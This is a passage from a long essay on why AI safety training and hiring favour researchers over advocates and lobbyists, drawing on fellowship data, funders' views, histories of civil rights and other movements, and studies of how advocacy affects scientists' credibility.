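80,000 Hours has given similar advice about becoming a grantmaker. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) quotes its example of someone who does technical safety work, becomes a manager at an AI company and then perhaps moves into grantmaking. This is only an example, and one Coefficient Giving grantmaker says the job was his first after graduate school. But if many grantmakers took this route, it would help explain why Green-Lowe found so few political experts among those who assess advocacy proposals.

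Finally, Clay argues that employers treat a research fellowship as proof of commitment. He imagines two applicants for a senior job managing people. One went through MATS, became a researcher and was promoted. The other has an MBA and years of experience managing staff at a technology company, and discovered AI safety in mid-career. Clay thinks many employers would consider the researcher more committed, even if the manager had pledged a tenth of their income to charity or founded a local AI safety group. The researcher would have done the fellowship anyway, while the manager has to make a special effort outside work.

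### What people who hire said

Rohin Shah's reply engaged most closely with these claims. Shah did his doctorate at Russell's centre in Berkeley and works on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, so he belongs to the group that Elmore says has the highest status. He thinks it is often a mistake to look at these questions in terms of status, but if he had to, he would rank leadership and strategy first in the safety community, with government and policy expertise "pretty high as well". He agreed that management and communications rank lower than they should, probably because technical people consistently underestimate them.

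Shah therefore disagrees with Clay about policy and mostly agrees with him about communications. He didn't mention lobbyists or protesters. Lobbyists need to understand government, which he says people respect, and do a lot of explaining, which he says people undervalue. Protest organisers also do a lot of explaining but need little knowledge of government. His ranking is one person's impression, but it suggests how effective altruists can sincerely say they value policy while campaigners feel looked down on.

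Shah would choose the former researcher over Clay's other applicant. He says he can train a technical person to be an adequate manager, and has done so, but can't give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities well. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed. This commenter had taught maths to non-technical people at an effective altruist organisation, and all of them dropped out.

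That is a good reason to prefer researchers for managing research, but not for advocacy. The Center for AI Policy's lobbyists had to explain the basics to congressional staff and did not need to judge which experiment to run next. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that, for governance jobs, many technically strong candidates did not know how government works, including how agencies differ and how Congress makes policy. The interviewees said people learn this from mentors and from working in government, and can't get it by reading. By Shah's logic, an employer who needs a lobbyist should hire someone who already knows Congress and teach them about AI. But the MATS study included few governance interviews, so it is a better guide to technical jobs.

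Shah also doubted that commitment decides many applications. He sets a low bar for it himself, and has hired at least four people who looked less committed to effective altruism than either of Clay's applicants. But he conceded that a fellowship such as MATS helps in another way, because employers know what doing well in it looks like. He thought his team could plausibly have rejected two or three of those four if the person reading their applications hadn't recognised what made them stand out. This supports Clay's conclusion, but for a different reason. An employer who knows MATS well but little about congressional offices will tend to underrate the former staffer, even without thinking any less of government.

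A more charitable explanation for the lack of beginner jobs outside research is that mistakes there can do more harm. One commenter said that a weak researcher mostly wastes a mentor's time, while a weak operations worker can seriously damage an organisation. Clay said organisations had told him the same. Muehlhauser has a similar worry about advocacy. If employers think a clumsy lobbyist can make enemies for the whole field, they will want experienced ones, and beginners will have nowhere to learn even if everyone admires lobbyists.

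Other cases are harder to explain without prejudice. Someone with more than 20 years in public health, most of them in government, wrote on the Forum that several people in AI safety had told them former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for the field. The writer replied that public health officials constantly make decisions with too little information. This is one person's account, and the remarks were made in general conversation and about particular projects, not about a specific job. But the remarks are hard to reconcile with what interviewees say, which is that government experience is what governance candidates most often lack.

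### Newer programmes, and what they train people for

In April 2026, Żurek found roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, which she guesses produce several hundred graduates a year. Some of these must be among the research fellowships Clay counted, because they train people to write about policy. Most of the policy fellowships had plenty of applicants, but at least a few left places empty. Żurek suggests this may be because too few applicants met the basic requirements. Many technical fellowships left places empty too, so the empty places are not evidence that people avoid policy.

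The other main estimates come from Kairos and Constellation. They run the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley for "generalists" who want to manage projects, recruit people or found organisations. Both were advertising the residency, so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

| Kind of programme | Number of programmes | Fellows a year | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
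| Technical and policy research | About 20 | 2,000 to 2,500 | Residency organisers |
| Non-research jobs | About 7 | About 300 | Residency organisers |
| Governance and policy, including research | 15 to 20 | Several hundred | Żurek |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The first two show seven or eight research fellows for every fellow in anything else. This is roughly how existing jobs are divided, since the organisers estimate that a few thousand people now work in AI safety research and a few hundred in other roles. Reproducing that balance is a mistake only if, as Green-Lowe argues, the balance is wrong.

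The newer programmes have mostly helped people who want to run projects and organisations. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, the first residents were planning workshops for professionals, compiling a directory of talent, supporting university groups and working as chiefs of staff. The residency's organisers had also said they would welcome a fellowship for communicators or a scheme to move people into policy careers. Constellation's Astra Fellowship, which pairs newcomers with senior advisers, now covers governance, strategy and building up the field as well as technical safety. ML4Good, which trains aspiring researchers, has created a governance course for people who don't want to do research.

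None of these programmes exists mainly to produce lobbyists or campaigners. The closest suggestion in reply to Clay was PauseAI's local organising, which a commenter recommended because it teaches political advocacy and could take many more people. It may be good training, but a hiring manager who thinks poorly of PauseAI won't count it in an applicant's favour.

Advocacy experience may not count for much with funders either. Żurek asked a grantmaker in AI governance why so few of the people who assess advocacy have ever done any. The grantmaker replied that such experience is less useful than it seems, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked and often disagree about it. The grantmaker also said that a young person who shares the funder's values is usually a better choice than an experienced outsider. Żurek adds that this grantmaker had become a grantmaker early in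 their own career.

But policy researchers get just as little feedback, and a former lobbyist might be able to tell whether an applicant's plan for Congress is realistic without knowing whether the resulting law would reduce the risk. If other funders share the grantmaker's opinion, ten years of lobbying will count for little when someone applies for a job choosing which lobbyists to fund.

### Low status or few jobs

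Clay's figures suggest that low status does not keep newcomers away from roles outside research, because programmes for those roles have many applicants for each place. A programme that accepts 2 per cent of applicants has at least 50 for every place, whereas a research fellowship that accepts just under 5 per cent has a little over 20. The comparison is rough, because it rests on three programmes, and people can apply to a management fellowship without the coding skills that a technical one requires. Research fellowships may also have rejected many of the applicants. Still, many people evidently want to do this work when somebody offers to train them.

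The residency's organisers accept that many people apply, and say the problem is their quality. They say a research job often attracts dozens of qualified candidates, while a non-research job attracts hundreds of applicants, of whom between zero and five meet the main requirements. These include strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety, which people mostly acquire inside the community. But in a set of interviews with experienced professionals and the organisations they were trying to join, one hiring manager reported routinely finding at least 20 people per round who seemed qualified to go further. The shortage may therefore partly be of experienced people who are already in the community.

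Low status does not seem to put off experienced outsiders. The 18 professionals in those interviews came from technology, law, government, communications and other fields, and at least three had left secure, well-paid jobs to try to work on AI safety. The hiring process discouraged them instead. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Several hiring managers said they screened for applicants' values by asking which events they had attended and which programmes they had joined. A former congressional aide who is very good at lobbying could do badly on such questions.

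The simplest alternative explanation is that there are few advocacy jobs. *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a Forum post, argues that an employer with 300 good applicants will choose whoever can start fastest with the least supervision, even if others would be excellent after a few months' training. Advocacy has fewer jobs than research. Green-Lowe counted about 56 full-time equivalent advocates in the United States. If a fifth of those jobs fell vacant each year, there would be about 11 openings, and one fellowship of 15 people would more than fill them. The same assumption gives about 40 openings in research. Given those numbers, someone deciding what to train people for could reasonably choose research without any opinion about whose work is more admirable. However, the number of advocacy jobs depends on funders, so a full explanation would also have to cover why they fund so few.

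Jobs outside the community are more plentiful. An 80,000 Hours staff member once pointed out that its job board listed 715 openings across all causes, while only about 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves effective altruists. The same person recalled that 80,000 Hours had received around 500 applications in one search for an adviser, and thought many useful jobs elsewhere drew few or no applications from Forum readers. This is some evidence that members crowd into jobs their community recognises, a habit one leader complained about in 2019. It doesn't show that they avoid government in particular, and some government jobs are open only to citizens, or to people who live in Washington or have a law degree. Żurek found almost no public information on what governance organisations want to hire for, so it is hard to say whether policy jobs are scarcer than technical ones.

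Pay also draws people towards research. University organisers would be natural recruits for jobs that involve building up the field, but Żurek says most still want to become researchers. Her reasons, neither of which concerns status, are that they usually study computer science and that technical jobs tend to pay better. She does think status matters for potential leaders of organisations, because leading an organisation in AI safety, unlike in business or politics, often brings little reward beyond what a technical researcher gets.

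This conflicts with Shah's view that leadership is probably the most admired role. Shah has much more experience of the field than Żurek, who had been in it for four months, but he sees it from inside a large AI company. Many leaders were researchers first, and both views could be right if their standing comes from that research. In that case, a political organiser who founded an advocacy group would have less standing.

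Training capacity also limits how many people can enter the field. MATS Research found that too few senior researchers were available to supervise beginners, so employers looked for people who needed little help and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. Beginners in advocacy may find it even harder to get a supervisor, because the field employs far fewer advocates than researchers. Lobbyists from outside the movement are also less likely to know anyone whose recommendation a safety organisation would recognise.

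The evidence that low status deters applicants is weak, and scarce jobs, lower pay and a lack of training explain more of the reluctance to apply. Attitudes probably affect employers and programme designers more, by influencing which experience they value in applicants and which jobs they think are worth training people for. That would put advocates at a disadvantage even if no student thought less of them.

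### Data that would separate the explanations

Records of where fellows go could show whether policy jobs are harder to find than research jobs. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up more than 600 current fellows and alumni of nine fellowships and found that about 11 per cent had gone on to take another one. A second fellowship can mean that someone failed to find a job. At Talos, which prepares people for governance work, 12 of 62 (19 per cent) had taken another fellowship afterwards, against 15 of 218 (7 per cent) at MATS. But the rate was only 10 per cent at GovAI, a governance research centre, and 20 per cent at ERA, another of the nine. The numbers are small and the cohorts finished at different times, so the figures do not establish a difference between policy and technical work.

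Placement rates are no clearer. MATS reports that 80 per cent of alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and Talos claims 70 per cent, or 58 of 83. The two may define success differently, and *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit of 17 programmes, notes that the Talos figure comes from a donation appeal. Only two of the 17 published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. None had compared its fellows with rejected applicants, so the fellows might have found the same jobs anyway. In one survey of MATS alumni, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend.

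The audit proposes to find out by comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the admission cutoffs that most programmes use. These applicants should be almost equally able, so a later difference between them is probably due to the programme. The scores seem unreliable enough for this to work. When a senior researcher rated 60 junior colleagues a second time, the average hardly changed, but individual ratings often changed by more than a point out of ten, and one of the two who turned out best had first been rated below average. Since MATS takes about 60 people at a time and some programmes fewer than 20, several programmes would have to combine their records. They would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis for reusing the scores.

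The audit's main measure is whether people work full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. To test Clay's claim, it should also record what kind of work they do. If a smaller share of admitted applicants than of near misses ended up in policy or advocacy, that would suggest research fellowships draw people away from those careers, as the residency's organisers believe. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to a different proposal, admitting strong applicants at random, because he thinks AGI is only a few years away and every cohort counts. Comparing admitted applicants with near misses would not change whom MATS admits.

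Employers could test their hiring practices more cheaply. They could remove the names of fellowships from a batch of applications and see whether the shortlist changes, or advertise the same advocacy job at two salaries and count the qualified applicants. Low status would be the most likely explanation if good candidates still did not apply for a secure advocacy job that paid as much as a research job. If hundreds of good candidates applied and most were rejected, the problem would be a shortage of jobs.

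## How other social movements have treated their campaigners

Nobody seems to have tried such tests in AI safety, but sociologists and historians have long studied how older movements paid their campaigners and how the money affected them. Much of this work concerns the American civil rights movement. Researchers know far more about money than about respect, because they can still count donations decades later, while the surviving evidence of contempt is mostly in private letters.

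### Radical groups and the income of moderate ones

The sociologist Herbert Haines tested a popular view that the civil rights movement's radicals did more harm than good. In a 1984 article and a 1988 book, he used donations to measure what he called radical flank effects, the ways radicals' actions help or harm the moderates in their movement.

*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reviews Haines's book, which ranked seven organisations from moderate to radical, from the National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) to the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Haines estimated how much each received between 1952 and 1970 from outside sources, including individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. The moderates' income generally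 rose from 1957 onwards. It should have fallen as the radicals became prominent if they were driving supporters away. The movement's total income grew dramatically in the 1960s, but the income of CORE and SNCC fell after 1965.

Haines also pointed out that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and that these acts met demands the NAACP and the Urban League had been making for years. He concluded that white donors and officials became more willing to support the moderates when faced with radical alternatives.

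The data are poor. Morgan notes that 46 per cent of Haines's income figures were estimated or missing, and that Haines says the Black Panthers and Black Muslims frightened people towards the moderates but doesn't include either group's income. The timing also fits other explanations, since donors were richer in the 1960s and many sympathised with the marchers. Haines counted government money too, and the government was spending much more on poverty by then. The Urban League's income was so large that *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin, charts the other six groups separately. Haines's figures are therefore better evidence that radicals didn't ruin the moderates' fundraising than that they improved it.

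In AI safety, Anthropic's gifts to the more moderate Public First Action came a few years after Elmore's first protest, which resembles the pattern in other movements. But the protests aren't needed to explain the gifts, because Amodei already favoured mandatory testing.

### Experiments on radical flanks

Experiments avoid the problem of timing because researchers decide who hears about the radicals. In 2022 the social scientists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate. They kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied whether the movement also had a radical group. Participants supported the moderate group more when there was a radical one, because the moderate group then seemed less extreme and they identified with it more.

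Radical tactics, such as destroying property, caused the effect, but radical demands did not. This gives less reason to hope that PauseAI US will make the Center for AI Policy's successors look reasonable. PauseAI US makes a radical demand, a worldwide pause, but its tactics are placards, leaflets and chants. If the result carries over, the group neither helps nor harms moderates much. Stop AI, whose founders wanted to break the law, according to Elmore, is closer to the radical groups in the experiments.

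But in six experiments that Feinberg and Willer published with Chloe Kovacheff in 2020, people supported a movement less after reading that its protesters had behaved in extreme ways. Both findings can be true if the radical group loses support while a more moderate group gains some. A grantmaker who cares only about moderate laws might then be glad that the protesters exist and still see no reason to fund them.

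In November 2022 members of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after, and reported in 2024 that those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The researchers couldn't control who noticed the protests, so this is a correlation, but it agrees with the experiments, and the participants were reacting to real events.

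All of this work measures public opinion, but Green-Lowe's lobbyists needed congressional staff to invite them back, and staffers may judge a whole field by its most embarrassing member. The comparison also works only if people can tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades, but even a member of the EA Forum confused PauseAI with Stop AI, and a newspaper reader is much more likely to make that mistake.

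### Money that came after the protests

In the 1970s the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that professional organisations, with paid staff and outside money, accounted for much of the rise in activism in the 1960s. If so, a movement without rich backers would have trouble getting started. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested this in 1986 by comparing newspaper records of Black protest with funding records. According to *Organizational Issues*, their main finding was that the protests came first and outside money followed. Funding for civil rights organisations declined after 1973, once the disruption had died down.

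Most of the money went to moderate groups, especially after the mid-1960s, and Jenkins and Eckert concluded that it "channeled" the movement's organisations in a more moderate direction. But they didn't think funders had bought off the radicals. Donors knowingly gave some grants to militant organisations, apparently because they wanted to support them. The money also didn't seem to distract the movement from its more militant aims.

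The Ford Foundation's grants show that philanthropic money can reach a movement late and then grow quickly. Grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 per cent of its domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40 per cent in 1970, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The foundation had new leaders, and its programme staff were pressing for more support for racial justice. Congress had passed the two most important civil rights laws by then, so Ford's money can't explain them.

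Scholars disagree about how the Ford Foundation's grants affected CORE. Robert Allen argued in 1969 that the foundation used them to tame CORE and move it from Black power towards Black capitalism. HistPhil's *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (2020) describes Karen Ferguson's later history as showing that the two organisations already shared moderate liberal ideas. Such disputes are often hard to settle because grant records look much the same whether a funder changed a group or chose one that already agreed with it.

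Channelling describes AI safety fairly well, since Coefficient Giving has mostly turned advocacy groups down without trying to change them. By the standards of the 1960s, it is not unusual for a young protest group to have no foundation behind it, so PauseAI US's trouble with large funders is weak evidence of any special contempt within effective altruism. However, effective altruists say they look for neglected opportunities before other donors find them. If they behave like the Ford Foundation, they are falling short of their own standard, whether or not they respect campaigners.

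Another difference is that civil rights campaigners had churches and members before they had grants. In AI safety, the funder was there years before the first protest and paid for much of the field, so a group that loses a grant has much less to fall back on.

### How the NAACP came to fight segregated schools

The most detailed account of a funder changing a campaign concerns the Garland Fund, which existed to support radicals. In 1920 Charles Garland, a Harvard student, refused an inheritance of about $1 million because he blamed private property for people's unhappiness. Roger Baldwin, who had just founded the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), persuaded him to accept it and give it away. The fund began work in 1922, with a board that included socialists, union organisers and a few communists. James Weldon Johnson, a leader of the NAACP, was the board's only African American member.

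Megan Ming Francis (2019) argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that the Garland Fund turned the NAACP away from its main cause, stopping lynchings, and towards fighting school segregation. She calls this "movement capture", in which private funders use their money to shape the agenda of an organisation that needs it.

Garland had told his directors not to control the groups they funded, and at first they only responded to applications. In May 1929, as the money ran down, the Fund's treasurer, Morris Ernst, complained that hardly any project excited the board. The directors stopped taking applications and began designing projects in committees. Francis traces the change in the NAACP's priorities to that decision. The successive plans were as follows.

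| Date | What the money was for | Amount | Share for racial violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922–23 | Publicity for an anti-lynching bill | $3,365.50 | All of it |
| October 1929 | Equal rights in schools, voting, railways and juries | $294,000 to $314,000 proposed | $10,000, the smallest item |
| May 1930 | Lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing | $100,000 approved, by 6 votes to 5 | None |
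| 1933 | Lawsuits over schools and transport | $20,000 requested, $10,000 approved | None |
| 1934 | Lawsuits over schools | The same $10,000 | None |

Francis has three main kinds of evidence. The first is Johnson's 1924 advice to the Fund, which put the campaign against lynching first and school funding last among five suggestions. The second is about 320 sets of NAACP board minutes from 1911 to 1940, which she read and coded. Racial violence was the most frequent of her four subjects every year until 1931, when education rose sharply. The third is the letters of Walter White, who was handling the proposal for the NAACP. He told Morris Ernst in March 1930 that if the treasurer would say specifically what he wanted, "I will give you what you want." When he sent the draft, he added that he had no pride of authorship.

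The letters show that White felt he was writing what someone else had told him to write. It is less clear what he would have written otherwise, because the letters Francis quotes are mainly about costs and delays. She interprets his slowness as quiet resistance, which is possible, but people can be slow with grant applications for other reasons. The minutes are weak evidence of who chose the subject, because a board with money for school lawsuits will discuss schools at every meeting either way. Johnson's advice is stronger evidence, though he gave it five years before the committee drew up its plan.

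John Fabian Witt, a legal historian at Yale, disagrees with her. According to Dan Ernst's (2020) summary in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, Witt first replied that the NAACP's leaders had subtly turned the Fund's money towards plans they already had. Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, adds that the stock market crash cut the grant to barely $30,000, and that the lawsuits used only 3 per cent of the Fund's lifetime spending.

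That figure is weak evidence, because capture depends on how much the money matters to the recipient. The NAACP had never had a donation of $1,000 or more from a foundation or large donor before Garland's, and its own legal defence fund stood at $1,068 in 1924. The pledge of $100,000 was more than 90 times that amount. But the NAACP and its lawyers continued the school campaign for two decades after the Garland money ran short, until the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. People rarely work that long on a project they took up only to please a donor. Francis herself says that the NAACP continued some of its anti-lynching work in Congress.

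Witt has since lost interest in who captured whom. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025), he describes "mutual remaking", in which the Fund brought Black organisations and trade unions together and each learned from the other. In *Part I* (2025), he argues that lawsuits did not compete with mass organising, because the people who planned the litigation wanted it to educate Black workers and protect them from violence so that they could organise. Francis and Witt could both be partly right, since the NAACP's leaders may have found good uses for a plan they would not have chosen.

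The Fund's directors respected the NAACP's competence but deferred little to its judgement. Their committee recommended it over every other group as "more effective per dollar spent" and called Baldwin's own ACLU a "spendthrift bunch of wastrels", yet the directors felt able to decide what the NAACP should work on. An AI lobbying group could likewise have generous funders who admire its staff but choose which bills it works on. Coefficient Giving took a step towards designing projects when Berger said his staff might spend their time starting new organisations, which is roughly what the Garland directors decided to do in 1929.

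The Garland Fund also had advocates among the people who gave out its money, a version of what Green-Lowe wants. It had no full-time staff for most of its life and relied on directors who knew the movements from the inside. Witt writes that this made conflicts of interest almost unavoidable, and that a growing share of the grants went to projects that insiders sponsored. Having Johnson on the board probably helped the NAACP get its grant, but it didn't make the board follow his advice.

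Tax law may have affected movements' methods too. The legal scholar David Pozen has proposed that American rules since 1969 push foundations towards lawsuits, because groups that litigate get clearer tax benefits. Witt is unsure, because a movement that needs its methods in a fixed ratio should respond to a tax break for one by doing more of them all. But he concedes that when members disagree about the right mix, a tax break can strengthen one side. AI safety is in that position, since its members disagree about how much lobbying the field needs, and the deduction for gifts to research charities favours those who want less.

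### What professional staff change

In a 1988 study, Suzanne Staggenborg followed American abortion-rights groups over time and looked at who ran them. She distinguished between entrepreneurs, who start movement organisations, and professionals, who make careers of running them. *Organizational Issues* reports her finding that professionals tend to introduce formal rules, such as membership lists and voting procedures, which help a group survive when conditions are bad. Their organisations also move towards more conventional tactics and form coalitions more easily.

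A funder who wants durable groups that officials will meet therefore has a good reason to prefer professionals, even if the funder has nothing against volunteers. But professional groups cause less disruption. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in 1977 that the poor give up too much when they become less disruptive, because they win concessions through disruption and lose their power as their organisations grow. After a long debate, scholars mostly accepted that organisations do tame movements but sometimes help them win.

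The Center for AI Policy partly fits Staggenborg's account, since much of its founding team left once it hired professionals. But it used conventional tactics from the start, and its professionals couldn't save it when donations fell, because formal rules do little to protect a group that depends on a few donors.

### Campaigners whom the experts doubted

Elmore expects effective altruists to come round to supporting a pause once it becomes popular. Experts have been wrong about campaigners before, and the fight for same-sex marriage is an often-cited example. In the early 1990s the main gay rights legal organisations would not bring a suit for three couples in Hawaii who wanted to marry. Some of their lawyers thought it was too soon, and others didn't want marriage to be the movement's goal. A local lawyer, Dan Foley, took the case. In 1993 the state's supreme court ruled that Hawaii would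 need a compelling reason to refuse the couples a licence.

The doubters' fears then came true. Congress passed a law against federal recognition of same-sex marriages in 1996, Hawaii's voters let their legislature reserve marriage for opposite-sex couples in 1998, and around thirty states eventually wrote bans into their constitutions. The US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, seventeen years after Foley's clients lost the Hawaii vote.

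It is hard to say who was right. The Hawaii case brought same-sex marriage into national politics, perhaps years sooner than it would have got there otherwise, but it also provoked laws that took two decades to remove. The final victory owed a lot to cautious insiders. Mary Bonauto, who argued for the couples before the Supreme Court in 2015, worked for an organisation that had publicly warned against rushing into federal court. Two celebrated lawyers ignored such warnings and sued in 2009. They restored same-sex marriage in California but did not get the national ruling they wanted. The experts disagreed with the newcomers mainly about timing, as Shulman does with Elmore.

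The campaign for a nuclear freeze is a closer match for PauseAI. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Many arms-control specialists thought this too crude. They doubted that anyone could verify it, and some feared it would prevent changes that made the arsenals safer. The public liked it much more. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, polls found large majorities in favour, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution backing a freeze the following year.

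The two governments never agreed to a freeze. President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in 1984. Three years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles, and historians still argue over how much credit belongs to the movement and how much to Mikhail Gorbachev. This is a sobering precedent for supporters of a pause, because the freeze had both favorable polls and the crowds that PauseAI US lacks, and it still didn't get the policy. It may have changed what politicians thought they could get away with, but that is much harder to measure. Forsberg's career also shows that the same person can be both an expert and a campaigner.

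### The insiders' climate bill

The methods experts prefer can also fail. In June 2009 the US House passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. Large environmental groups had worked out much of the approach with major companies, hoping their agreement would win over Congress. Senate leaders gave up on the bill in July 2010 without a vote.

In a long 2013 analysis of what went wrong, the political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that the environmental groups had bargained in Washington and treated the public as an audience for advertising, while conservative activists organised locally and frightened Republicans away from any compromise. She contrasted this with health care reform, which became law in March 2010 after a broad coalition organised for it in many states. She wanted climate campaigners to build lasting local organisations behind a policy that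 ordinary people could understand, such as a carbon price that pays them the proceeds.

Some critics thought she had blamed the wrong people. The climate writer Joseph Romm argued that she blamed President Obama too little for not fighting for the bill. Others pointed to the recession, and to Democratic senators from coal states who would have been hard to persuade in any year. A few more local chapters might not have won the bill the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Health reform is also only one comparison, and Democrats had made it a higher priority.

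Skocpol's argument is a serious answer to Leicht, who warns that a popular movement could ruin AI safety's credibility with officials. The environmental groups had credibility with officials in 2009, but it was not enough against opponents who could threaten to unseat members of Congress. However, Skocpol was describing an issue that had divided voters for years. A modest audit rule that few voters have heard of might still pass quietly, which is roughly what the Center for AI Policy was hoping for.

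### The campaigns that nobody remembers

Scholars chose nearly all of these cases because something important had already happened. This creates survivorship bias, the error of judging by the examples that lasted. Suppose experts doubt 100 campaigns and 90 of them fail, so the experts are right nine times out of ten. If historians then write about all 10 successes and only 2 of the failures, readers will see experts proved wrong in 10 cases out of 12. A campaigner who cites the suffragettes or the Hawaii couples is choosing from a similarly skewed set of cases.

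The same bias can make funders look more successful than they were. People remember the Garland Fund for the lawsuits that led to *Brown*, but its records also show many failures. It gave $55,000 to a socialist newspaper that folded within months, lost nearly $40,000 in bail money when labour organisers fled to the Soviet Union, and backed one failed strike after another. Baldwin said it had mostly given "blood transfusions" to organisations that were already dying.

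More than a quarter of the Fund's grants went to periodicals and publishers, and a fifth went to workers' education. Together, these are the closest equivalent to what AI safety funders spend on research and training. Witt doubts that they achieved much in a country where three film studios were spending over $110 million a year by the end of the 1920s. He thinks the Fund's most successful early work turned events into publicity, as the newspaper advertisements against lynching did. NAACP leaders believed those advertisements sharply reduced lynchings in the mid-1920s. They had run the campaign, so their opinion is not independent, but the campaign cost the Fund less than $4,000.

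A complete record like this is more useful than an account of a famous victory, because it includes the grants that went wrong. Only the main funders could compile the equivalent for AI safety, which would list every advocacy group that has asked them for money since 2023, what they decided and why, and what the group did next.

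## What happens to scientists who become advocates

Many researchers fear that people would stop trusting them as experts if they campaigned as Forsberg did. Open Philanthropy's staff worry that officials will stop listening to advocates who make bad arguments. But a researcher's standing also depends on fellow scientists and employers, who may react quite differently from the public. Social scientists have tested the public's reaction most carefully, mostly in studies about climate scientists.

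### How the public reacts

People generally approve of advocacy by scientists in the abstract. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed about 900 people in the United States and Germany. One of her co-authors reported in Scientific American that 74 per cent of the Americans and 70 per cent of the Germans wanted climate scientists to advocate specific climate policies. The team also surveyed about 1,100 researchers, who were more hesitant. Only 59 per cent of those in the United States thought they should advocate particular courses of action.

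People can support advocacy in a survey and still trust an individual advocate less. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in a 2014 experiment, published in 2017. They asked 1,235 American adults to read a biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one version of a Facebook post by him. In one version, Wilson only described new evidence. In the others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without naming a policy, argued for cutting emissions from coal power stations, or argued for building nuclear power stations.

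Wilson's credibility fell noticeably only when he argued for nuclear power, according to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, which members of the team wrote for The Conversation. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reported the researchers' conclusion that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate. But the experiment used at least five versions of the post, and no more than about 250 people read each one, so it could have missed a small loss of credibility. The findings also may not apply to repeated advocacy, because a single post is easy to ignore, or to scientists unlike Wilson, an older white man who matched the stereotype of a scientist. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned against treating them as "a green light", *Public may be more accepting of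 advocacy* (2017) reported.

The nuclear result suggested that scientists lose more credibility when they advocate controversial policies, and members of the same group tested this the following year in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). They gave 2,453 American adults a short opinion article by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some articles only described the danger. Others also called for a law, either to warn the public, such as with signs about hand-washing, or to impose something, such as a yearly flu shot for every American. *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019) fixed errors in the data, and the table uses the corrected figures. The middle columns show the change in Wilson's credibility, on an 8-point scale, compared with the article that only described the danger.

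| Topic | Law to warn the public | Law to regulate or mandate | How controversial the second law seemed (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 | 4.10 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 | 3.50 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 | 3.17 |
| Climate change | +0.30 | −0.01 | 3.82 |

The loss over flu shots and the three gains of 0.26 or more are statistically significant, but the other changes could be due to chance. The flu shot loss is modest, about a quarter of the typical spread in people's ratings.

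Controversy can't be the whole explanation. In a separate test, 202 people rated the climate regulation almost as controversial as the flu mandate, yet Wilson lost no credibility by proposing it. The articles differed more in how readers saw his motives. They thought he cared less about serving the public when he proposed compulsory flu shots, but not when he proposed climate regulation. A scientist may keep his credibility after making a controversial proposal if readers think he wants to serve the public.

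In a newer experiment, reported in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) showed 996 Dutch adults one of two versions of a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. In the neutral version, a fictional professor explained the effects on the local climate. In the other, he also told readers to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers rated the advocate slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more sensitive and caring. The researchers had expected no difference.

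Garden tiles are about as uncontroversial as a climate topic can be, yet readers who were less worried about climate change tended to rate the advocate lower than the neutral professor, while more worried readers rated him higher. The average can therefore hide lower ratings among the people an advocate most needs to persuade. The advocate's version was also more personal, so readers may have liked the story about his garden more than his advice. His readers were no more likely to feel they should do something about their own gardens.

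### When advocacy looks partisan

The clearest evidence of lost trust comes from scientists who reveal their politics. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) examined the Twitter posts of about 98,000 American academics between 2016 and 2022. It found that 44 per cent had taken a side on abortion, climate action, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 per cent of other American users. The study then asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real ones.

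| Scientist's apparent politics | Loss of credibility compared with a neutral scientist | Fall in willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderate Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderate Democrat | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strong Democrat | 11% | 10.7% |

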